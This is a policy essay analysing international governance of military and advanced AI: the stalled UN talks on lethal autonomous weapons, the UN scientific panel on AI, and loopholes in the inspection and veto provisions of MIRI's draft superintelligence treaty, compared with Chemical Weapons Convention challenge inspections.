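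Human Rights Watch reports that changes demanded by Russia, the United States and others had removed references in earlier drafts to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to humanitarian law. These cuts matter for any future verification body because an inspector can examine a weapon's design files, test results and logs before anyone fires it. Compliance with the law of war mostly shows in how an army uses the weapon, and investigators may have trouble reaching the site at that point. WILPF reports that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

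There is also no settled definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The report contains a "characterization" of them, but another United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that this is descriptive and open to later revision. The word "lethal" also causes difficulty because, as Boulanin points out, lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon and what effects it has, rather than on its design. Inspectors who found a drone in a warehouse could not tell from the hardware alone whether a rule on lethal autonomous weapons covered it.

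The review conference opened on 16 November. Before noon Russia had blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* quotes its representative promising "full, positive and constructive support" the same day. Russia cited what it called irresponsible behaviour by the EU, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports that Russia demanded numerous changes to the final document later in the week.

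The Russian objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates argued over a few words through the last night. They finished after four in the morning on 21 November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). They did not reach the conference's regular task of reviewing how states were applying the existing convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

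Nations agreed that the expert group will develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on actual rules, but this failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The outcome is still stronger than the 2021 mandate because it specifies a product and a deadline, which is three years shorter than the one the United States had suggested for a non-binding text.

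The mandate asks states to develop the instrument "by consensus", according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. A state that wants no rules can therefore refuse every draft until the 2028 deadline passes, which leaves no rules by default.

Russia's opposition may not fully explain the result. On the eve of the decision, a diplomat told Exame that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, and diplomats quoted by Antena 3 contrasted Russia's bad faith with the Americans' search for a compromise. But Antena 3 also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. When one state is prepared to block a decision openly, others with doubts don't have to object themselves, so it is impossible to know how many more objections there would have been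 if Russia had withdrawn its own.

### Moving to the General Assembly

The same proposals pass easily in the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority and no state has the veto that permanent members hold in the Security Council. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia voted no, arguing that the resolution undermined the expert group in Geneva. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) cover further votes. The Straits Times reports the latest vote, on a text that called for negotiations on rules.

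| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has barely changed in three years, but the states opposed are now more important. In 2023, the five states that voted against were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. In October 2026, they were Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea and the United States. China abstained both times. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the 163 votes in favor only put pressure on the holdouts.

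The majority could go further and write its own treaty. Governments did this with landmines and cluster munitions, which they banned through separate processes after the Geneva convention had disappointed them. There is some basis for doing the same with autonomous weapons, since officials from 96 countries attended consultations on them in New York in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). But after the Assembly committee's vote that November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still looked to the Geneva group and the 2026 conference to start negotiations.

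The objection to leaving Geneva is that a ban would be of little use if the countries joining it made no such weapons, as diplomats quoted in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) warned. Campaigners answer that landmines and cluster munitions have become practically outlawed worldwide, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. The stigma does seem to have restrained some governments that never signed. It would probably work less well for autonomous weapons, because a drone that chose its own target can look exactly like one that a soldier steered, whereas a landmine is recognisable once it explodes. Inspectors would need access to the drone's software or logs to tell the difference, and a treaty without the main producers gives them no right to it.

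The military powers take part in the Geneva talks, and any of them can stop the work. Negotiators in New York can finish a text, but the most important parties may ignore it. Moving the talks to New York therefore makes sense if the aim is to establish a norm or isolate the holdouts, but much less if the aim is to inspect them.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

In August 2025, the Assembly also set up an expert body for AI in general, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year, the panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It presents the report to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

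No single state can block appointments to the panel. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list of 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation, and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under the Geneva rules, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

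Governments don't approve the panel's text either, which is the main difference from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies. IPCC scientists write the reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, so it is hard for a government to insert a false statement, though it can still get a true one removed. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on cutting emissions deleted material that grouped countries by income, although it remained in the full report.

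Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later as mere academic opinion, because it has accepted each sentence. Delegates also often catch phrases that nobody outside the field would understand. The AI panel's reports lack these benefits, and a government that voted against creating the panel can easily ignore them.

At four IPCC meetings from January 2024 to October 2025, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima, governments failed to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the current cycle. The European Union and many small island states wanted them in time for the UN's review of climate action in 2028. India and Saudi Arabia were among those resisting, arguing that a compressed schedule would leave developing countries too little time to contribute research and review drafts. That is a fair concern for ministries with few climate specialists.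 Whatever the motive, delay would also leave the 2028 review without the newest findings.

The AI panel's rules prevent both kinds of obstruction. No delegation can hold up a sentence of the report, and because the resolution requires a report every year, governments do not have to negotiate a timetable before the scientists can start. If governments disagree about AI policy, the report still appears by default.

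A majority in the Assembly could still appoint a weaker panel when the three-year terms end, though this would take far more votes than blocking a text in Geneva. The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. Excluding military uses probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, but it leaves autonomous weapons to the forum where Russia can block the agenda. The boundary will be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since a system that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an air-defence network.

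The panel's most serious limit is that it works from existing research. It has no right to test a model, question a company's staff or demand records. A developer can keep a dangerous capability out of the annual report by leaving its results unpublished, without having to dispute the text or lobby a government.

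## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and would let inspectors enter data centres and test models, which the UN panel cannot do. No government has adopted the text, and the team calls its numbers best guesses. It is still the most detailed draft treaty on AI, and a hostile lawyer would find several loopholes in it.

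The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits the size of training runs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling was low even for 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. An undeclared cluster above that size is a breach whatever it is used for, so inspectors only have to find the chips to establish a breach.

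### A Council of two

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews models, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints. Other countries may join the agreement, and the Council may invite them to its debates, but they have no vote.

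The Council takes every "proactive" decision by consensus, and without consensus it does nothing. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft lists no exceptions, so the veto appears to cover even an order to pause a dangerous training run.

A member can weaken the system without refusing an inspection. The Director-General serves for four years, and the draft has no procedure for filling the post if the Council can't agree on a successor. The members adopt and fund the budget, and the draft also has no provision for a year without one. A government that rejected three candidates in a row would attract much less attention than one that turned inspectors away, but after a few months it might weaken the system nearly as much.

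The veto exists because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other decide alone who enters its data centres. Scher and colleagues write that the arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They also want few members, so that few governments have to agree to a rule change. The Council could grow, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers. Each new member would bring another veto, so if all five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined, five governments could block an inspection instead of two.

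### A suspected site, day by day

Suppose that on day 0 an engineer tells American officials about a warehouse in China with 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, which began a forbidden training run that morning. (A Chinese accusation against the United States would follow the same path.)

The United States notifies China, the Director-General and the Council under Article XI. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. On day 5 it replies that the building belongs to a bank and contains ordinary servers. The reply is on time, and the draft sets no standard for clarifications. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit because digital developments spread fast, and they think even five days may be too long.

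The United States now asks for a challenge inspection. Article X allowed it to ask on day 0, without waiting for the clarification, though a government with only one witness might prefer to hear the answer first. The Council has to approve the inspection by consensus. China sits on the Council, and no rule makes an accused member step aside, so it can block the request by voting no. It can also stall the request by proposing that the Council ask for more information, as Article X allows. Because the Council has no deadline, the request can then stay open for months.

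If China did consent on day 5, it would have to grant access within 24 hours. But Article X also requires both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection to approve the team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors. These would help if parties could not later reject inspectors they had already accepted, but the draft does not specify whether they can. China might therefore grant access on time and still block the inspection by rejecting every proposed inspector.

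During those 24 hours, other parties may watch the site, and officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles leaving it. Under that wording, the officials could be the accused state's own police. The searches would probably catch a lorry full of servers, but the operators could still send the trained model out over a cable.

Even after a successful inspection, the matter returns to the Council, which alone can determine that a violation took place. The Council would need China's consent to do so, to demand the chips, or to call for sanctions.

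In the second case, China reports a similar site in a country allied with the United States. The ally has no seat, so it cannot block anything on its own. The United States would probably hesitate to veto the inspection openly, partly because that would look like complicity and partly because it does not want even an ally to build superintelligence. Instead, it asks for time to study the evidence. It agrees after three weeks, and the Council calls for the inspection on day 26. The ally has until day 27 to grant access. It offers access on time but rejects two teams, so inspectors it accepts do not enter until day 30, though arguably nobody has broken a rule.

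A country with no ally on the Council would fare worse, because the United States and China could agree on day 5 and have their team inside on day 6.

### What the delay is worth

In real training, chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100 reaches 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.9 days. A thousand of them need about 29 days.

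Applied to the ally's case, this gives the following amounts of training, counted from day 0 as multiples of the limit.

| Day | Event | With 10,000 H100s | With 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Acknowledgement due | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Clarification due | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Earliest access after a clarification | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 26 | Council calls for the inspection | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| 30 | Inspectors enter | 10.3 | 1.03 |

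Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 1.2 and 11.7 days. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which let the chip work about twice as fast.

The larger site passes the limit before its government has to explain anything. The team deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects models to become dangerous, which makes this less alarming. On day 6 the warehouse has done less training than DeepSeek-V3 needed. By day 30 it has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that MIRI says about 30 models had exceeded by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A week's delay is therefore much less serious than a month's.

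At the smaller site, the run could finish within the same month. If training began on the day of the report, inspectors arriving on day 6 would find a fifth of a forbidden run completed, and by day 30 the whole run would be complete. Training may also have started long before the report that triggers the inspection procedure. If the report about 1,000 chips came on day 20 of the run, a prompt inspection would begin on day 26, three days before the run reached the limit. A four-day dispute over who the inspectors should be would then let the run pass the limit before they arrived.

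Anyone cheating has to choose between speed and concealment. The chips alone at a site with 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site of that size. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips and give them no role at 100, but a site that small would need most of a year to reach the limit.

Delay also destroys less evidence here than in many inspections. The operators can delete the logs in minutes, but the chips themselves prove the breach, and the operators could not move 10,000 of them overnight under surveillance. With several weeks, they could split the chips into 625 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have trouble tracing the chips.

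### The earlier draft and majority voting

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from MIRI's team, would not let any single state veto an inspection. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would set up an international agency with a 15-member Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would automatically have seats, and all parties would elect the other ten members.

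| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection goes ahead if | a majority of the Council approves | every Council member approves |
| The accused must approve the inspectors | Yes | Yes |
| Access deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Inspections per country per year | 20, unless a majority changes the number | 20, unless all members agree to change it |
| Emergency rules after 30 days | Lapse unless a majority approves | Lapse unless all members approve |
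| No answer to a request to train | Counts as approval after 30 days, if the agency has not asked for more time | No training |
| Who can block an amendment | Any party | Any Council member |

Under the earlier rules, China would have one of the 15 votes on inspecting the warehouse. The inspection needs eight votes in favour, so China would have to persuade seven other members to withhold theirs. Denying the Council a quorum would be easier. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of its members, or ten, attend, so China and five other members could stop the vote by staying away. The earlier draft also requires the Council to seek consensus for 24 hours before voting, but this sentence appears among the rules on technical changes and may not apply to inspections.

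Majority voting would have moved the obstruction to a later step without ending it. The accused state would still have to approve the inspection team, and having just lost a vote, it would have a strong motive to reject proposed inspectors. Majority voting would also have made it easier for a hostile bloc to harass a country with inspections. Eight governments could send a team into American data centres on weak evidence, learn something each time, and return about every 18 days until they reached the cap of 20 inspections.

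In the newer draft, this cap does little to protect the United States or China, because each can already refuse any inspection of its own territory. It may even help them obstruct inspections, since a Council member could consent to 20 harmless ones by the spring and invoke the cap for the rest of the year. Twenty could also be too few when no one is obstructing. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre, since both use enormous amounts of power. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, a country with more than 20 smelters would reach the cap before all of them had been visited.

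Returning to majority voting would not change how the newer draft works, because a majority of a two-member Council is both members. If the accused member had to step aside, the accuser would decide alone, which amounts to inspection on demand. The cap would then matter more, and both powers might accept 20 visits a year. The alternative is to add members to the Council, but each power would then have to accept that the others could outvote it. Neither seems likely to sign on those terms, so the earlier draft may be better at authorising inspections but worse at getting the two main AI powers to join.

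Amendments, however, are harder to obstruct under the newer draft. Under the earlier draft, any party could block a change to the treaty's main text. If the Council recommended the change, silence for 90 days would count as consent, but a single objection would still defeat it. The newer draft leaves amendments to the Council, so only its members can block them.

### Approval before training

Under some of the draft's rules, a party that causes delay holds up its own work. Article IV requires a government to report any planned training run above 10²² FLOP, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. An American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing, at the facility, before it starts. If the developer withholds data, the technical body may refuse the run, so a developer that disputes access delays only its own project.

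One state can still block the decision, but here doing so prevents the training. The rule does not cover running existing models, but it would apply to even short training runs in a large data centre, since 10,000 H100s pass 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes.

The veto also lets each power obstruct the other's industry. Under the draft, an inspector may withhold approval indefinitely without giving a reason. China could hold up an American model for reading X-rays during a dispute about tariffs, and the United States could retaliate in kind. A developer in Brazil would need approval from both countries, though Brazil would have no vote on the Council. The technical body may grant a presumption of approval to safe categories such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but any Council member can veto that too. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger will think preventing one catastrophic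 run is worth losing some useful models, but governments that consider the danger remote will see that as a heavy loss.

The earlier draft instead let a developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend this period as often as it wanted by giving notice. This protects developers from a slow bureaucracy. But an agency without money or staff might fail to send even the notice, and a party that had withheld both could then train without approval. Requiring written approval prevents training from going ahead just because the agency hasn't responded.

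Article VII applies the same principle to hardware. Owners of declared clusters must accept continuous verification, which can include cameras, power measurements, resident inspectors and repeat runs of the work they say the chips did. If the technical body concludes that these methods can't rule out forbidden training, the owner must switch the chips off until the methods can. At the team's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a site with 10,000 would cost about $310 million. If the chips stay useful for four years, each idle month wastes about $6.5 million, so an owner who blocks the cameras soon has a financial reason to restore them. Article VI similarly requires chip factories to stop production wherever monitoring is not feasible.

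Scher and colleagues acknowledge that today's remote monitoring probably has security holes, so under the shutdown rule an honest operator could lose the use of its chips because the inspectors' tools are immature. A Council member can also veto the shutdown order.

The bigger problem is that the shutdown rule works only on chips the inspectors know about. In the example, the warehouse would keep running while the bank that had declared its cluster argued about cameras. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, enough for 10 to 100 such warehouses. The rule therefore depends on an accurate count of chips beforehand, which the draft tries to improve through sales records, searches of the black market and rewards for owners who come forward.

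Delay has the opposite effect under the emergency rules, because emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research when waiting would create a security risk. For example, according to an estimate cited in the paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If researchers made a similar discovery, the Director-General might lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A Council member that wanted to exploit the discovery would only have to delay approval for 30 days, and it might be able to block the change immediately, since each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

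Because the measure lapses after 30 days, one frightened official cannot close an industry indefinitely. That is a reasonable time to check whether the alarm is justified, but the draft does not say whether the Director-General may renew the measure. The draft could instead have kept the lower limit in force until the Council agreed to lift it, which would give the member that benefits from the discovery a reason to take part in the review.

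### Independent verification

Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers as well as inspections. Article X commits the United States and China each to run a verification programme with its own intelligence services, and the technical body must share everything it receives with both. No party may interfere with another's national technical means or hide things from them. Governments must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and contracts that forbid employees to report violations are void. If China vetoed an inspection of the warehouse, the United States would still have evidence from its satellite pictures and its engineer.

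This is a good answer to much of the criticism of the veto. No council vote could force China or the United States to open a data centre to inspection, so the other side loses little under the consensus rule. Two governments that trust their own intelligence services may be able to keep to an agreement even if they never agree on a report.

Yet intelligence is a poor substitute for inspections in some cases. It is weakest for the small sites where a month's delay matters most, and satellites cannot show what a declared cluster is computing. It is also less persuasive. If the United States accused China based on a secret source, other countries would have to decide whom to believe before imposing sanctions. They would find it harder to dismiss a report by inspectors China had approved.

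The team's other defence is that governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have little reason to obstruct a search for attempts to build it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. But the essay also describes as plausible a world in which one of the two powers is fairly sure of the danger and the other has only enough doubt to pause. The doubtful power might well see a secret project as insurance. By secretly continuing training, it could hope for a decisive lead, whereas an ally that held back troops in 1943 gained no superweapon by doing so.

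In another post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and disrupt projects in countries that refuse to join. This seems right for most such countries, which depend on the coalition for hardware. The argument is much less reassuring about the United States and China, which would control much of the supply.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI with general human-level abilities. It proposes new models instead, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

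Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and sketch six stages that might lead to it and beyond. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles the early stages. In the third stage, the two countries would test ways of verifying chip use before committing to limits. That would be a good time to discover that one side rejects every inspector, because nothing would yet depend on the result.

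### Force and withdrawal

If a party blocks every other remedy, Article XII allows the use of force. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, without the Council's permission, sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must act proportionately, publish its reasons and stop when the threat is over, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves this way under any agreement, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and discourages abuse. They hope the deadlines of hours and days are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting.

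The Council has no deadline, which undermines this hope. A government cannot know how long to wait for a ruling that may never come. The exception for emergencies may also cover so many cases that the rule rarely applies. If 10,000 H100s can finish a forbidden run in 2.9 days, almost any large undeclared site looks like an emergency, and a state could claim that it had no time for sanctions, a claim that becomes more convincing with each day of obstruction.

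An accused party that refuses inspection may also be innocent. A defence ministry might refuse inspectors because its computers hold war plans, and outsiders could not tell its refusal from that of a guilty party. Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information but does not set out managed access, which might settle the question without exposing the plans. Article VII provides for less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but only for clusters that a party has declared. Without an inspection, the attacker alone would judge the evidence. The definitions in Article II make that judgment easier, because they presume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence.

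The Council reviews each attack afterwards, again by consensus. If the United States or China carried out the attack, that country could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

The threat of force is also least credible against the states with the most power to obstruct. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but in both cases the attackers were far stronger than their targets. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would accept an airstrike on its territory as legitimate verification just because it had signed Article XII. Fear of escalation might keep both from cheating, but it might just as well keep the victim of cheating from responding.

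A party can also leave with 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that time, it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or destroy them under supervision. A state leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate, and the team notes that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The draft also does not suspend a departing Council member's veto, so that member could obstruct the supervision of its own disarmament for a year. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times the limit.

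Scher and colleagues list several stronger barriers that they left out of the draft treaty. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or move important clusters to third countries that could confiscate them. New chips could also carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so a government that stopped cooperating would soon lose the use of its chips without a council vote. Other proposals develop this kind of automatic trigger further. But the locks would also let any government whose approval was required stop another country's hospitals and banks from using AI, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

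## Chemical weapons inspections and the case of Syria

MIRI's draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out its voting rule, under which a suspected state and its allies can rarely stop an inspection. The convention has been in force since 1997, has 193 parties, and bans both the possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance. It had supported more than 7,000 inspections by the time of Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a study by a former OPCW official who had advised the treaty's negotiators. These were routine visits, mostly to places that governments had declared. The convention also provides for challenge inspections of undeclared places, but no government has requested one in almost 30 years.

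### A challenge inspection hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request an inspection of any place on another party's territory (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The OPCW cannot start one itself (*The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, Michigan Journal of International Law). The requesting state describes the suspected breach, supplies the information behind its suspicion, and names the airport or other point of entry. It sends the request to the OPCW's Director-General and the 41-state Executive Council at the same time.

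The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may vote. Meanwhile, the Director-General prepares the team, and the Council's debate may not delay this work. If the Council makes no decision within the 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead.

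The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rest of the timetable from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex. The hours below count from the team's arrival in the country and apply to an undeclared site.

| Latest hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected party learns which site the team will visit |
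| 12 | The inspected party starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | It has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | It gives the team access to the site |
| 192 | The inspection ends after at most 84 hours, unless the inspected party agrees to more |

The inspected party's best chance to stall is to dispute the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that Syria would have offered a much narrower perimeter than the one requested. The convention's Verification Annex forbids this, since any alternative must contain the whole requested area. Proposing a larger perimeter would work better. During the negotiations, inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples only in a 50-metre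 strip outside the line, so a line drawn two kilometres out keeps them well away from the suspicious building. The annex says only that the alternative "should" normally stay close to the original, which leaves room for argument.

This gains the inspected party at most 72 hours. By hour 108, it must admit the team to the area originally requested, whichever perimeter the two sides have agreed on. Including the 12 hours' notice, a government that uses every permitted delay has five days to clean up.

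At most declared sites, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours. Undeclared sites are likelier hiding places, but they get four times as long because one may be a military base with no connection to chemistry, whose commander has never prepared for foreign visitors.

While they wait at the perimeter, the inspectors take over the watch on the exits and may search departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. Someone could easily carry out a hard drive under these rules, though removing drums of chemicals would be hard. Chemical evidence is also harder to erase than computer logs. Greengarden notes that chlorine reacts with wood, concrete and soil to leave compounds that inspectors can detect long after the gas has gone.

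The annex addresses disputes over personnel before an inspection begins. The team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected party. Governments receive the OPCW's list of inspectors beforehand and can reject names on it, but they may not remove anyone from a team once they have notice of its inspection. They must also issue visas in advance, valid for at least two years. MIRI's draft has no such protection.

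### Managed access

Inside the site, the inspected party may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may let only one inspector into a room. It must still give the greatest access it can. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.

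The two sides may also agree to let the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. Suppose a site has 20 buildings, four of which contain traces of nerve agent, and the inspectors may enter five. If they choose at random, they have about a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one of the four. If only one building contains traces, the chance falls to 25 per cent, so a good tip about where to look helps more than entering several extra buildings.

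Another permitted measure lets laboratories report only whether samples contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products. This protects a company's recipes, but it also means that a site storing chlorine for bombs could pass inspection. Chlorine is not on the lists because industry uses it widely, and it counts as a chemical weapon only when somebody intends to use it as one. According to Greengarden, chlorine was used in most of the chemical attacks in Syria.

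The inspected party sees a draft report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it, though the OPCW decides whether to agree. The final report must also assess how much access the inspectors had, so there is a record if a government hides too much.

### Votes to approve and votes to stop

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, uses the opposite voting rule. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members within 96 hours. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because some states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it.

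| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Vote required | 31 of 41 to stop | 30 of 51 to approve |
| Time to vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the vote falls short | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Fewest members who can stop it | 31 | 22 |
| An abstention helps | The requesting state | The suspected state |

Abstentions matter most because many governments prefer not to take sides. In June 2018, 152 states attended an OPCW conference that voted on a measure aimed mainly at Syria. Trapp reports that 82 voted for it and 24 against, and 46 did neither. If the OPCW Council divided in the same proportions over an inspection, six or seven members would oppose it, far fewer than the 31 needed to block it. On the test-ban Council, 27 or 28 members would support the inspection, too few to approve it even though supporters would outnumber opponents by more than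 three to one.

A suspected state can get abstentions much more easily than votes in its favour. It can ask friendly governments to stay away, or give undecided ones a reason to want more information. Under the chemical weapons rule, abstentions don't help the state, because blocking the inspection requires 31 governments to declare publicly that the request is abusive.

The approval rule is easier to justify in the test-ban treaty, because the treaty's inspections would be far more intrusive. A team could stay for 60 days, and the Council could add another 70. The team sends a progress report within 25 days, and its work then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling for samples needs a separate majority in favour. Governments can therefore decide at the start whether the evidence justifies an inspection, but they cannot easily interrupt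 one that has begun.

A rule that favours inspections needs protection against nuisance requests. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council can make an abusive requester pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention is milder, in that its Council reviews whether a request was abusive and considers whether the requester should bear some of the cost.

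### Why no state has asked

Alliances may explain why nobody has used challenge inspections despite the favourable vote. Uppsala University researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great-power patron. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

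The data do not establish the claim, because the published analysis gives no figures on patrons and counts only the provisions that governments wrote into treaties. Those counts cannot show why governments later left a provision unused. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), by a second team using the same database, found 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, nine of which relied on an international institution's inspectors. This finding helps in deciding who should carry out challenge inspections of AI, but it doesn't explain why governments are reluctant to request them.

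The claim is still plausible for Syria, which had Russia's protection. Russia could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, so a government that requested an inspection would have made an enemy and taken on the burden of proof with little prospect of sanctions, even if the inspectors found weapons. Russia could not have stopped the inspection itself, which would have taken a three-quarters vote in the OPCW Council. Greengarden names twelve members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported air strikes in response, more than enough to prevent such a vote.

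In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agents but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American chemical weapons specialist cited by Greengarden, suggested that the US government did not want to reveal its intelligence, because a request must include the information behind it. That concern would have been a smaller obstacle in Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos.

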